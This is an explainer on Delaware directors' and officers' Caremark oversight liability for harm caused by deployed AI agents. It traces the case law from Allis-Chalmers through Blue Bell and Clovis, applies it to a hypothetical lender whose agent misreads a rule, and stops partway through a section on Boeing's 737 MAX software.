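# Director oversight liability for failures of deployed AI agents

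## What are director oversight liability and deployed AI agents?

Director oversight liability is the personal liability of company directors for failing to supervise the business. Directors who make no honest attempt to learn about a serious danger, or who learn of it and knowingly do nothing, may have to repay the company what it lost as a result. American lawyers call such a suit a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery case.

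An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing records, spending money or running code. A company that uses one in its own business is a deployer, whether it built the agent or bought it. Most directors of a deployer will never see the agent at work, but they may still be legally responsible for whether anyone in the company was monitoring it.

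### Directors and officers

Shareholders supply a company's capital, but under Delaware law the directors manage the company. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes this as a cardinal precept. In a large company, the directors do little of the managing themselves. They meet several times a year, approve the strategy, and hire and fire the chief executive. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* allows this because it requires only that the business be run "by or under the direction of" the board. It also requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI system cannot be a director.

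The chief executive, the heads of finance and law, and any other officers appointed by the board or under the bylaws manage the company day to day. A person can be both an officer and a director, as the chief executive usually is. An officer or someone more junior will normally decide to deploy an agent, and the board will learn of it through reports, if at all. The same statute protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers, employees and carefully chosen experts tell them. This protection is much more useful to a director who received a wrong report than to one who never received any.

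### Care, loyalty and exculpation

Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care concerns how they make decisions. A court will look at how long they had to study a proposal, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and forbids them to put their own interests first. *The Delaware Way*, a guide from the State of Delaware, explains that directors also may not have the company break the law for profit, and must make good-faith efforts to see that it has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. It requires directors to try in good faith to have a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and to respond to what it shows.

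Delaware courts are reluctant to punish directors for decisions that turn out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted with care and in good faith, and leaves their decision alone unless a challenger can upset that presumption, for instance by showing that most of the board had a conflict of interest. Suppose a board studies a plan to replace most of its call centre with AI agents, questions the managers and approves the plan, and customers then leave. Shareholders who lost money as a result would have no case. Even where a board prepared poorly, the usual test is gross negligence, which the State of Delaware describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. The reasoning is that shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who feared being judged in hindsight would take too few.

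However, the business judgment rule protects only decisions. A board that never considered its AI agents has made no decision to protect, and the duty of oversight addresses this kind of inattention.

A company's charter can also protect directors through an exculpation clause, which frees them from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, even through gross negligence. Delaware began allowing these clauses in 1986, during a crisis in the market for directors' and officers' insurance, and most public companies there now have one. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code, the clause cannot free directors from liability for disloyalty, acts or omissions "not in good faith", knowing violations of law or improper personal gain.

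A shareholder who proves only that the board was careless about its agents, or even grossly careless, will recover nothing from directors protected by an exculpation clause in the company's charter. The shareholder has to prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knowingly disregarded their duties. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin, distinguishes negligence from a breach of loyalty, which the charter cannot excuse, by whether the failure of oversight was sustained or conscious.

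Officers owe the same basic duties as directors, and since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's these have included the duty of oversight, according to Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*. In 2022 Delaware allowed companies to exculpate certain senior officers, including the chief executive and the heads of finance, law and operations, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Authorizes 102(b)(7) Exculpation of Senior Officers* (2022). But that protection does not cover suits "by or in the right of the corporation", which suits over failed oversight normally are. An executive who deployed a faulty agent could therefore owe damages for gross negligence even if the directors who ignored it would not.

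### What makes a system an agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that uses AI to "select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each action". The lack of human approval for each action is the key part of this definition. When a customer asks about a refund, a chatbot can explain the refund policy, while an agent can look up the order, decide the case and send the money. A chatbot's mistake usually has to pass through a person, who may catch it, before it does harm. An agent's mistake may already have sent a payment or deleted a file, and the agent may repeat it a thousand times in a morning.

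The line between the two is not sharp. Many products mix conversation with action, and a company can let an agent issue refunds of up to $500 on its own but require a clerk's approval for larger ones. For a board, knowing which actions go through without anyone's approval matters more than the label.

The word "agent" can also mislead. In law, an agent is ordinarily a person with authority to act for somebody else, such as an employee who may sign a contract for an employer. An AI agent is not a legal person. It has no money and nobody can sue it, so a human being or a company has to be responsible for what it does. Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They are arguing for a legal registry of agents, so they have a reason to stress this gap, but technical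 permission and legal responsibility are distinct with or without a registry.

### How widely companies use agents

Estimates of AI agent use from late 2026 vary a good deal, mostly because surveys count different things. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) is McKinsey's annual survey, published in August. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported that they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Agents that write software account for a good part of the use at larger companies, 31% of which were scaling them.

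EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) gives a much higher figure, with 79% of respondents reporting agents in live use and not just on trial. Only 20% said they used agents broadly and consistently across the business. Genpact sells services in this field, and a company needs only one agent in one department to count among the 79%. Official statistics don't show how many companies use agents, because the US Census Bureau asks about AI of every kind, including plain chatbots. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts data from the bureau's October release, which put recent AI use at 40.7% of businesses with 250 or more employees.

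McKinsey's figure is probably the best guide for large companies, which are also the ones whose shareholders sue, but it doesn't measure how much freedom the agents have. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of organisations that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said that they let agents make certain changes to live systems with only automated checks and no human review, or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may be partly due to who happened to answer. Even at the lower figure, most respondents had removed the human reviewer from some decisions or were planning to.

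A survey of official projects will miss agents that employees adopt without asking. Blycha and colleagues believe that employees do this in most organisations and that directors are often unaware of it, which would mean that some boards are deployers without knowing it.

### From an agent's error to a suit against the board

A hypothetical lender puts an AI agent in charge of requests from borrowers who have fallen behind on their payments. For five months the agent misreads a rule, turns away people who qualify for relief and charges them late fees. The error costs the lender $100 million, of which $60 million is refunds to the borrowers and $40 million is penalties paid to regulators.

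A shareholder who owns 1% of the lender has lost about $1 million in share value. But the $100 million loss belongs to the company, and so does any claim against the people who caused it. The shareholder therefore brings a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, and asks the court to make the directors repay the company rather than the shareholder. The board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves, so the shareholder must first show that this board could not decide fairly.

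The agent's error therefore leads first to a payment by the company and then to a claim against the directors, but this process can fail at any step. The victims may never find out what happened, or the board may have had a decent reporting system that happened to miss this fault. Because a derivative suit recovers the company's loss, harm to outsiders counts only to the extent that it costs the company money through refunds, penalties, lost business or other losses. If the lender's borrowers had never complained and the regulators had never noticed, the borrowers would have suffered the same injury, but there would have been little or nothing to claim from the directors.

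The company's own liability to the people it harmed is separate and usually easier to establish. The lender's borrowers would not need to show that any director acted in bad faith, or that the board knew the agent existed. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case cited by Blycha and colleagues, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The firm that supplied the software can also be liable. In the same year, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, whose AI screened job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employer's agent in the traditional legal sense. Governments sue companies too. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards. A judgment in such a case is against the company, and the directors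 become involved only if someone then sues them.

In securities suits, by contrast, investors claim that the company misled them and that they lost money on its shares when the truth came out. They sue for their own losses and keep what they win. Akin opens with the story of an unnamed public company whose staff used an AI tool to draft the chief executive's answers for an earnings call. Nobody checked the drafts thoroughly, and one of them misdescribed the company's compliance with disclosure rules. An inquiry followed, the share price dipped, and the error raised questions about both what the company had told investors and how the board had supervised its use of AI. Companies can also get into trouble for exaggerating what their AI can do or how much they use it, a practice known as AI washing, even if the AI itself never harms anybody.

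### Why Delaware, and what remains to be answered

Under the internal affairs doctrine in the United States, the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices. In *Cort v. Ash* (1975), excerpted in Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*, the US Supreme Court said that investors entrust their money to directors on the understanding that state law governs, except where federal law expressly provides otherwise.

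For most big American companies that state is Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* lists it as the legal home of over two-thirds of the Fortune 500 and nearly 70% of US stock market flotations. The report's total of 2.28 million entities is less relevant because most are limited liability companies and only about 426,000 are corporations. Delaware also has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges have written most of the modern American case law on corporations. Appeals go straight to the state's Supreme Court.

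Some companies threatened to leave Delaware, and in early 2025 people in the state worried openly about it. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that the Secretary of State thought the mood had since "really mellowed out", partly because of a new law, Senate Bill 21. She has an interest in saying so because business entities bring the state about $2 billion a year, but the number of corporations registered there did rise in 2025.

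Three questions remain. The first is whether directors can be liable at all for harm done by an AI agent. Carelessness is not enough for liability, and *Operational AI Washing*, published in Law360 by lawyers at the firm Akerman, noted that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the duty of oversight to a failure of AI governance. The second is what reporting a board needs to be safe from such a suit. The third and hardest is whether the threat of suit makes agents any safer, or whether companies respond with cosmetic compliance, meaning policies, committees and minutes that look like control of the risk but do little to reduce it.

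## What must shareholders prove to hold directors liable for failed oversight?

Shareholders must prove that the directors acted in bad faith. In an oversight case, this means that the board knowingly made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or knowingly ignored warnings. Shareholders must also connect that failure to the company's loss. Delaware's courts developed this rule in three decisions over 43 years.

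### Allis-Chalmers, Caremark and Stone

In the 1950s, employees of Allis-Chalmers, a maker of heavy machinery, secretly fixed prices for electrical equipment with competitors. The company and four employees pleaded guilty to federal antitrust charges, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to catch the scheme. The shareholders could not show that any director had known of it. Their best evidence was two government orders from 1937 that forbade the company to fix prices. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court held that these orders were not enough to alert the directors. Without some cause for suspicion, the board could assume that its employees were honest and had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to look for wrongdoing.

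This gave directors little reason to look, because a board that never looked would rarely find cause for suspicion. The Court of Chancery changed the rule in 1996, in the case that gave Caremark claims their name. Caremark was a healthcare company whose employees had overbilled and made improper payments for patient referrals (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Directors Monetary Liability for Actions or Omissions Not in Good Faith*, 2009). The company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors, and the two sides settled, mostly for promises to improve compliance.

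To decide whether the settlement was fair, Chancellor William Allen had to estimate how strong the claim was. He read *Allis-Chalmers* narrowly, as allowing directors to trust their employees but not to go without any means of finding out what those employees were doing. A board cannot supervise a company without information, and federal sentencing guidelines had recently begun to offer lower fines to companies with compliance programmes. He concluded that directors must try in good faith to have an adequate reporting system. But he wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show the lack of good faith needed for liability. He thought the claim against Caremark's directors was weak and approved the settlement, so no director was held liable.

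*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The bank had a compliance department, an officer in charge of money-laundering controls and regular reports to the board. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the directors had plainly tried to maintain an oversight system, even though it failed. The court also adopted Allen's standard as Delaware law and made the duty of oversight part of the duty of loyalty.

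### Why it matters that the duty belongs to loyalty

Oversight falls under the duty of loyalty, not the duty of care, so an exculpation clause doesn't cover a proven breach. The directors of the hypothetical lender with the faulty AI agent could therefore owe the company the full $100 million. But the shareholder must prove bad faith. *Loyalty's Core Demand*, an article on good faith in corporate law, stresses this requirement. After *Stone*, an independent director accused of poor monitoring is liable only for consciously failing to make a good-faith effort.

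Gold points out in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* that directors can now be disloyal without a conflict of interest, even while they intend to benefit the company. Ordinarily, people call directors disloyal when they enrich themselves at the company's expense. A director who ignores an agent's unlawful decisions because they are profitable for the company may therefore be disloyal despite gaining nothing personally.

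The court moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty, reasoning that a director who knowingly neglects the job is not being loyal to the company. Fiegenbaum's political explanation, in *Caremark's Politics*, is that Delaware's judges feared the federal government would take over part of corporate law. He describes the original duty, as a branch of care, as "effectively toothless". That probably overstates the difference between the old duty and the new one, since Allen had already made a lack of good faith a condition of liability, and the statute never allowed a charter to excuse acts "not in good faith". *Stone* settled that the duty belonged under loyalty, but it did not make a breach easier to prove.

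### The two kinds of oversight claim

In a reporting-system claim, the shareholder must show that the directors "utterly" failed to implement any reporting system or controls, a word that McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) quote from a later Delaware decision. Even a mediocre system is therefore normally enough to defeat the claim. Useful evidence mostly shows what was missing, such as a committee responsible for the risk, regular board time to discuss it, or instructions to managers about what to report. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about contaminated ice cream, gaps like these were enough for the claim to survive.

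A missing report does not prove bad faith on its own, since directors have to delegate most things. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) finds that courts look at how central the risk was to the company. It is normal for directors to delegate the oversight of office supplies, but if they delegate the company's most critical risks and accept whatever managers choose to tell them, a court can infer that they weren't trying. For a lender that uses an agent to decide thousands of hardship requests, the legality of those decisions might well be a critical risk, whereas an agent that books meeting rooms would not raise one.

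In a red-flag claim, the shareholder must show that the directors knew of evidence of a serious problem and consciously failed to act on it. According to Shapira, courts ask how clear the warning was, because boards constantly receive reports of possible dangers and cannot act on every one. A memo telling the lender's board that its agent was rejecting borrowers whom the law entitled to relief would be a strong basis for a claim, while a line in a quarterly report saying that AI agents "may produce errors" would be a weak one.

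In his March 2023 ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that shareholders bringing a red-flag claim must also show more than a "weak, inadequate, or even grossly negligent" response. A board that responded to the memo by ordering a review would probably not be liable for trusting the results, even if the review was badly done. A board would risk liability if it read the memo and did nothing else.

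### How a court decides what directors knew

Directors rarely admit to bad faith and are even less likely to record it. Shapira quotes a Delaware ruling about Walmart: "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions". So courts have to infer what directors were thinking from what they did and the information they had at the time.

For many years, as Shapira noted in an earlier article, *A New Caremark Era*, shareholders effectively had to show the directors' guilty knowledge before discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. Shareholders now commonly demand the company's books and records before they sue, then compare the board's agendas, minutes and papers with the dates of the events. If the company produces its board records on a subject and they contain no discussion of it, a court may infer that none took place. Emails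 can show that a director read a warning or asked managers to keep it out of the minutes, but since a 2025 change in Delaware law, shareholders usually get only formal board materials before suing.

The McDonald's case shows how a judge reads such records. Shareholders alleged that the directors had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Laster agreed that the directors knew about the problem. In 2018, workers filed a wave of complaints with the federal employment regulator, workers in ten cities went on strike, and a US senator wrote to the company. The board's audit committee also learned that the global head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had pulled an employee onto his lap at a company party in front of more than thirty witnesses. Laster called misconduct by the person in charge of preventing it "the most vibrant of red flags".

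But the documents also showed that the company had responded. In January 2019 its top lawyer sent a board committee a memo about the complaints and the strike, and in May he briefed the full board on new policies and training. The company also hired outside consultants and gave its franchisees more support. Laster therefore dismissed the claim against the directors. The question was whether they had tried in good faith, so he didn't have to find that these steps reduced harassment.

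After learning of Fairhurst's conduct, the audit committee took away half of his target bonus for the year and gave him a last chance. Laster treated this as a debatable business decision that the court would not second-guess. By the same reasoning, a board that learned of an AI agent's errors and deliberately left it running with tighter limits would have a much better defence than one that never discussed the errors, even if the agent then caused the same damage in both cases.

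The parties also disputed a sentence in the minutes, which recorded that the chief executive had described a 2016 incident involving Fairhurst "that had not been previously reported to Compliance". The shareholders read this as proof that the chief executive had known about the incident for some time and kept quiet. Laster rejected that reading because the context showed that an employee had only just reported the incident. At this stage of a suit, the judge must assume that the shareholders' allegations are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour, but not inferences that the documents contradict.

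The legal test concerns what directors actually knew, but judges can only apply it by considering what a director who was honestly trying would have done. *Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) traces this movement between subjective and objective standards through Delaware's case law, and argues that even when one dominates, the other remains. Shareholders who have no evidence of what a director thought about an AI agent could therefore still argue that nobody acting honestly would have left such an important system unsupervised.

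An agent's own logs are of limited use against the board. Even ten thousand error messages do not show that any director knew about the errors if only an engineer received them. The logs would be more useful in a claim against the engineer's boss.

### The link between the warning and the harm

A warning counts only if it is closely related to what later went wrong. Shapira describes courts as asking how directly the warning signs were tied to the "trauma" the company suffered. In a 2010 case about Dow Chemical, shareholders alleged that bribery had played a part in a planned joint venture with a Kuwaiti company, and argued that earlier bribery elsewhere in the business should have alerted the board. The Court of Chancery found the connection too weak, because the earlier bribes involved different managers, a different country and an unrelated transaction.

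Suppose the lender's board hears in January that a marketing agent has sent customers the wrong brochures. In June it emerges that the hardship agent has been unlawfully turning borrowers away. Both failures involve AI, but the directors learned almost nothing about the hardship agent from the January report. If the report had shown that both agents were built on the same model and that the model often misread written rules, the link between the failures would be much stronger. How similar two AI failures have to be is an open question, and it could be a difficult one for companies that run many agents on one underlying model.

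Whether shareholders can prove causation also depends on when the board was warned. If the hardship agent's errors cost the lender $20 million a month for five months and the board received a clear warning at the end of the third, the directors' failure to act could hardly have caused the first $60 million. The remaining $40 million would be easier to attribute to them, although Shapira reports that it's still unclear which test of causation applies in oversight cases and how courts should calculate damages.

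### Knowingly breaking the law

A board can also knowingly approve illegal conduct by the company. Lawyers call a suit over this a Massey claim, after Massey Energy, whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in 2010 and killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the company's leaders had treated safety rules as an obstacle to profit. In a 2011 ruling, the Court of Chancery took the allegation seriously and wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The court dismissed the claims in 2017 because another company had bought Massey, so the plaintiffs were no longer its shareholders and had lost the right to sue on its behalf.

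A Massey claim alleges that directors chose to pursue profit by knowingly breaking the law. Courts and lawyers often discuss these claims alongside Caremark claims, but as Shapira notes, they are technically not about oversight. It doesn't matter whether the plan made money, because directors who knowingly break the law for profit are not acting loyally.

An unlawful plan can be hard to tell from an ordinary legal risk, because large companies often act on a reading of the rules that a regulator may later reject. According to Shapira, courts look at how clear the legal obligation was and how pervasive the violations were. If the lender's directors approved the hardship agent on their lawyers' advice that an ambiguous rule allowed its method, and a court later disagreed, they would have taken a legal risk. If they knew that the agent was rejecting borrowers with a clear legal right to relief,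 and kept it because the fines would be smaller than the savings, they would have adopted an unlawful business plan. In that situation, excellent reporting to the board would strengthen the shareholders' case.

### Officers, including those who run AI

It was unclear whether officers owed a duty of oversight until January 2023, when Laster ruled in the McDonald's case that they do. He refused to dismiss the claim that Fairhurst had failed to act on warnings about harassment while he ran human resources. An officer's duty is mainly limited to the officer's own area. *2024 Caremark Developments*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that officers essentially have to report red flags up the chain of responsibility, especially those in their own field, and possibly "egregious" ones outside it.

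The oversight duty of a chief technology officer or chief AI officer could matter more than the directors' duty. These officers choose the agents, decide what the agents may do without approval and see the error reports, so they may well have received warnings that never reached the board. A chief AI officer who learns that an agent is breaking the law and keeps it from the chief executive would be much more exposed to liability than directors who never heard about it. A head of finance who came across the same evidence might also have to report it, if it was serious enough.

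An oversight claim against an officer still requires bad faith. The scooter maker Segway sued its former president, Judy Cai, alleging that she had neither dealt with problems in unpaid customer bills nor told the board about them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Developments* reports that the court dismissed these as "generic financial matters", far from the red flags that could make an officer liable. An officer in charge of AI who fails to tell the board that an agent is slow or over budget should likewise avoid oversight liability. But exculpation does not prevent the company from suing an officer for gross negligence in deploying an agent, and that case may be easier to win.

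Some lawyers expected the McDonald's rulings to produce many more suits. Within weeks, The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' and officers' liability, reported what its author believed to be the first prominent one, a suit by four institutional investors against directors and officers of Meta over human trafficking on its platforms. Suits against officers alone face an extra obstacle, because a board that is not itself at serious risk of liability can usually drop them.

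### What scholars dispute

Legal scholars disagree about what bad faith means and how often courts find it. In the 2006 *Disney* case, the Delaware Supreme Court gave three examples, summarised in H2O, an open law casebook: deliberately pursuing a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and intentionally ignoring a known duty to act. Oversight claims fall under the third. David Yosifon, a law professor at Santa Clara University, still finds bad faith "elusive in theory, doctrine, and practice" and turns to the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre for help, as described in Legal Theory Blog's *Yosifon on Escaping Bad Faith* (2026).

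Robert Rhee of the University of Florida proposed a tidier scheme in October 2026. His four forms of bad faith are intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste, which is a deal so one-sided that no rational person would approve it. He regards intentional misconduct as the basic principle and the other three as versions of it for recurring situations. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rhee on a Theory of Corporate Bad Faith* (2026), he also argues that courts should stop asking whether a director had a bad intention and instead ask whether the director knew the nature of the wrongful act.

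Rhee's test would help shareholders in cases about AI agents, where malice is unlikely. Suppose a director knows that an agent is turning away eligible borrowers but leaves it running, sincerely hoping that the next software update will fix it. The director doesn't want to hurt anyone, but under Rhee's test that hope might not be a defence. His language goes only slightly further than the cases do, since Laster also asked whether the McDonald's directors knew of a problem and consciously ignored it. Rhee also distinguishes private bad faith, which harms the company's pursuit of profit, from public bad faith, which harms its interest in obeying society's rules. Bubb and Cohen (2026), in *Splitting Caremark’s Atom*, likewise see the duty of oversight as a way both to protect investors and to enlist boards and shareholders in making companies obey the law.

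The other dispute is about how much the duty matters in practice. Shapira believes it has gone from one of the least relevant theories in corporate law to one of the most relevant. In his account, courts became more willing to examine what boards failed to learn, and shareholders got better access to internal documents. He also defends the duty because it makes it harder for directors to stay ignorant on purpose, hide behind cosmetic compliance or let the company break the law again.

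In *Oversizing Caremark*, Yehonatan Shiman (2025) studied all the Caremark cases decided in Delaware since the doctrine began and concluded that the supposed revolution in the duty of oversight is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices because they believe courts now demand more, but courts rarely hold anyone liable. In a September 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, Shiman noted that perhaps the first trial of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director began only in July 2025. The case was an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers, and the parties settled on the second day.

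Shapira emphasises shareholder claims that survive early dismissal, while Shiman emphasises findings of liability. Both can be right, because a claim that survives dismissal can lead to a large settlement without any court deciding that a director acted in bad faith. Ebrahim (2025) makes the opposite complaint to Shiman's, that the revived duty effectively abolishes the business judgment rule and makes directors personally liable for taking risks. This is hard to reconcile with how rarely directors lose, although fear of a long, public lawsuit could make a board cautious even if it expected to win.

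The meaning of good faith may also change soon. In November 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court accepted an early appeal on good faith in a case involving the internet company Cloudflare, after Laster sent his own ruling up for review. Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*, warned boards not to take the appeal as reassurance. The court could decide the appeal without addressing oversight claims, but any new definition of good faith would probably feature in the next oversight claim.

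## When have courts found a board's oversight inadequate?

Delaware judges have let oversight suits proceed when a board seemed to have no way to learn about its company's most serious risk, or seemed to know about the risk and do nothing. In these rulings the judges assumed that the allegations were true and decided only whether to dismiss the suit. No court has held a director liable in any of the cases below, and a trial might disprove some of the allegations.

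### Blue Bell's missing reports

In early 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American manufacturers, infected people with listeria bacteria, and three died. Blue Bell recalled all of its products, shut down every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's records and sued. VanHofwegen notes in the case brief *Marchand v. Barnhill* that managers had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak. Marchand alleged that none of these reports reached the board, and he found no mention of them in its minutes for that year.

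The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick recounts the reasons in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), an opinion about a different company. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and written procedures for handling customers' complaints. A vice president ran the plants and reported to the chief executive, and both gave the board regular reports. The court concluded that Marchand was complaining about controls that had failed, whereas a reporting-system claim requires that the board had none.

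The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2019. Most of the controls that had impressed the lower court operated below the board, and regular reports to the directors covered food safety only when managers chose to include it. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no process of its own for dealing with the subject. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with federal food rules did not protect the directors, because the court was considering what they had done to keep themselves informed. The court required only that a board "try" to set up reasonable monitoring at its own level, and it could infer from the alleged facts that Blue Bell's board had not done so.

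The hypothetical lender could have a long AI policy, a head of AI and error dashboards for its engineers, and still resemble Blue Bell if nobody was required to tell the directors that the hardship agent was unlawfully turning borrowers away. The directors would then find out only if a manager decided to tell them.

### How food safety became "mission critical"

The Supreme Court called food safety "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell. According to JD Supra, the court reasoned that the duty of oversight would be "a chimera" if managers could decide whether to tell the board about something so important. Lawyers adopted the phrase and now call a risk mission-critical when it is so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it.

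Blue Bell's main risk, food safety, was easy to identify. Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) concede in *The Blue Bell ice cream Listeria outbreak and its fallout* that the importance of food safety to a food company may sound like a truism. A bank with AI agents in twenty departments would find it much harder to decide which agents the board should hear about.

The phrase "mission critical" has also drawn attention away from the rule itself. McCormick points out that the Supreme Court's rule refers to "central compliance risks", which are roughly the most important laws the company might break. That term probably covers any mission-critical risk, and it can cover other risks too. Under this broader wording, the lender's board might need reports on whether the hardship agent obeys the law, even if hardship requests are a small part of the business.

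The Delaware Court of Chancery reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 ruling on the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen. The directors argued that the subsidiary at fault, a pharmacy business, was only a small part of the group. The court agreed that directors are not omniscient but let the suit continue because the company had "operated a criminal enterprise" through the subsidiary while the directors ignored warnings and tolerated a "woefully inadequate" reporting system.

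### The Blue Bell trial

The 2019 ruling only revived Marchand's suit, and the trial was more than six years away. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated the outbreak and decided that the company should pursue the claims itself. Marchand died in 2022, and in 2024 the committee handed the case back to the estate. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) adds that in December 2025 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected Blue Bell's argument that an earlier settlement in a related suit had released the claims.

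The trial opened before Cook on February 24, 2026. Bloomberg Law calls it the first trial of oversight claims in the Court of Chancery, although the Meta case had briefly gone to trial in July 2025. Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former chief executive, had already pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour over the outbreak. He testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food safety and sanitation inspection reports from the plants. He described staff and production meetings twice a week, monthly board meetings with detailed minutes, and an open-door policy for managers with concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) notes that his testimony lacked specifics.

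Kruse's testimony both helps and hurts the directors. A board whose leaders regularly read inspection reports appears to have been trying. But an open-door policy allows managers to bring bad news without requiring them to, which was the weakness the Supreme Court saw in 2019. Detailed minutes help directors only if they cover the right subject, and Marchand alleged that a year of minutes omitted the listeria reports.

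Cook seemed most interested in the US Army's complaints about sanitation in Blue Bell's plants before the outbreak. He pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the risk of a dangerous pathogen growing there, when they knew it and what they did, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026). The 2019 opinion was about a missing reporting system, but Cook's questions fit a claim that directors ignored red flags.

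The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published the following week, reported that the directors' testimony had "raised the court's eyebrows" about how the company monitored warnings. It still rated a win for the directors as highly probable, because bad faith is hard to prove. No post-trial decision appears to have come out by early December 2026.

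A ruling either way would give boards their first detailed guidance on how much evidence is needed to prove bad faith at trial. It might also weaken the duty in practice. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told Bloomberg Law before the trial that the court could set the standard so high "that it has no real bite".

### The warnings in Clovis's slides

The board of Clovis Oncology received the kind of reports that Blue Bell's directors lacked, and shareholders cited them as evidence against the board. In 2014 Clovis had no drugs on the market and depended entirely on investors' money. Its best prospect was Roci, a lung cancer drug that it was trying to get approved before a rival drug from AstraZeneca. The key measure in Roci's clinical trial was the response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrank meaningfully. Shareholders alleged that the trial's protocol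 counted a patient only after a second scan had confirmed the shrinkage. Including unconfirmed cases made the drug look more effective.

In June 2014 managers at Clovis showed the board a response rate of 58% and said it would improve as patients had their second and third scans. This meant that some of the responses could not yet have been confirmed. A slide from around September labelled the rate "Unconfirmed", and a December report warned that it could fall below 50%. The directors later signed an annual report and a share prospectus that relied on the inflated figures. In November 2015 the company disclosed that the confirmed rate was as low as 28% to 34%. Its share price fell 70%, wiping out more than $1 billion of market value.

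In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), Vice Chancellor Slights found the reporting-system claim weak because a board committee was responsible for compliance with drug regulations and the full board reviewed the trial at every meeting. But he allowed the red-flag claim to proceed. He inferred that the directors understood what "unconfirmed" meant in the trial results, because they were experts in the field, the protocol was well known in the industry, and the company was using those results to raise money. He wrote that the careful observer in such a company is "one whose gaze is fixed on the company's mission critical regulatory issues".

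The directors replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had accepted unconfirmed results for interim reports. Slights left that dispute for later in the case. He also warned that the shareholders would have trouble proving causation, because Roci may not have worked, in which case better oversight would not have saved it.

Suppose the lender's directors receive a monthly table of how many of the hardship agent's refusals staff had to reverse. If that number rises for five months and none of them asks about it, the table becomes evidence against them. By Slights's reasoning, a director who joined the board as an AI expert would find it especially hard to claim they didn't understand the figures.

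### Boeing before and after the first crash

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing everyone on board. The position of the engines tended to pitch the plane's nose up, so Boeing had added software that automatically pushed it down. The software relied on a single faulty sensor and activated too readily, and Boeing had not explained it adequately to pilots or regulators. Of the systems in these cases, this software comes closest to being an AI agent, because it acted without a person's approval.

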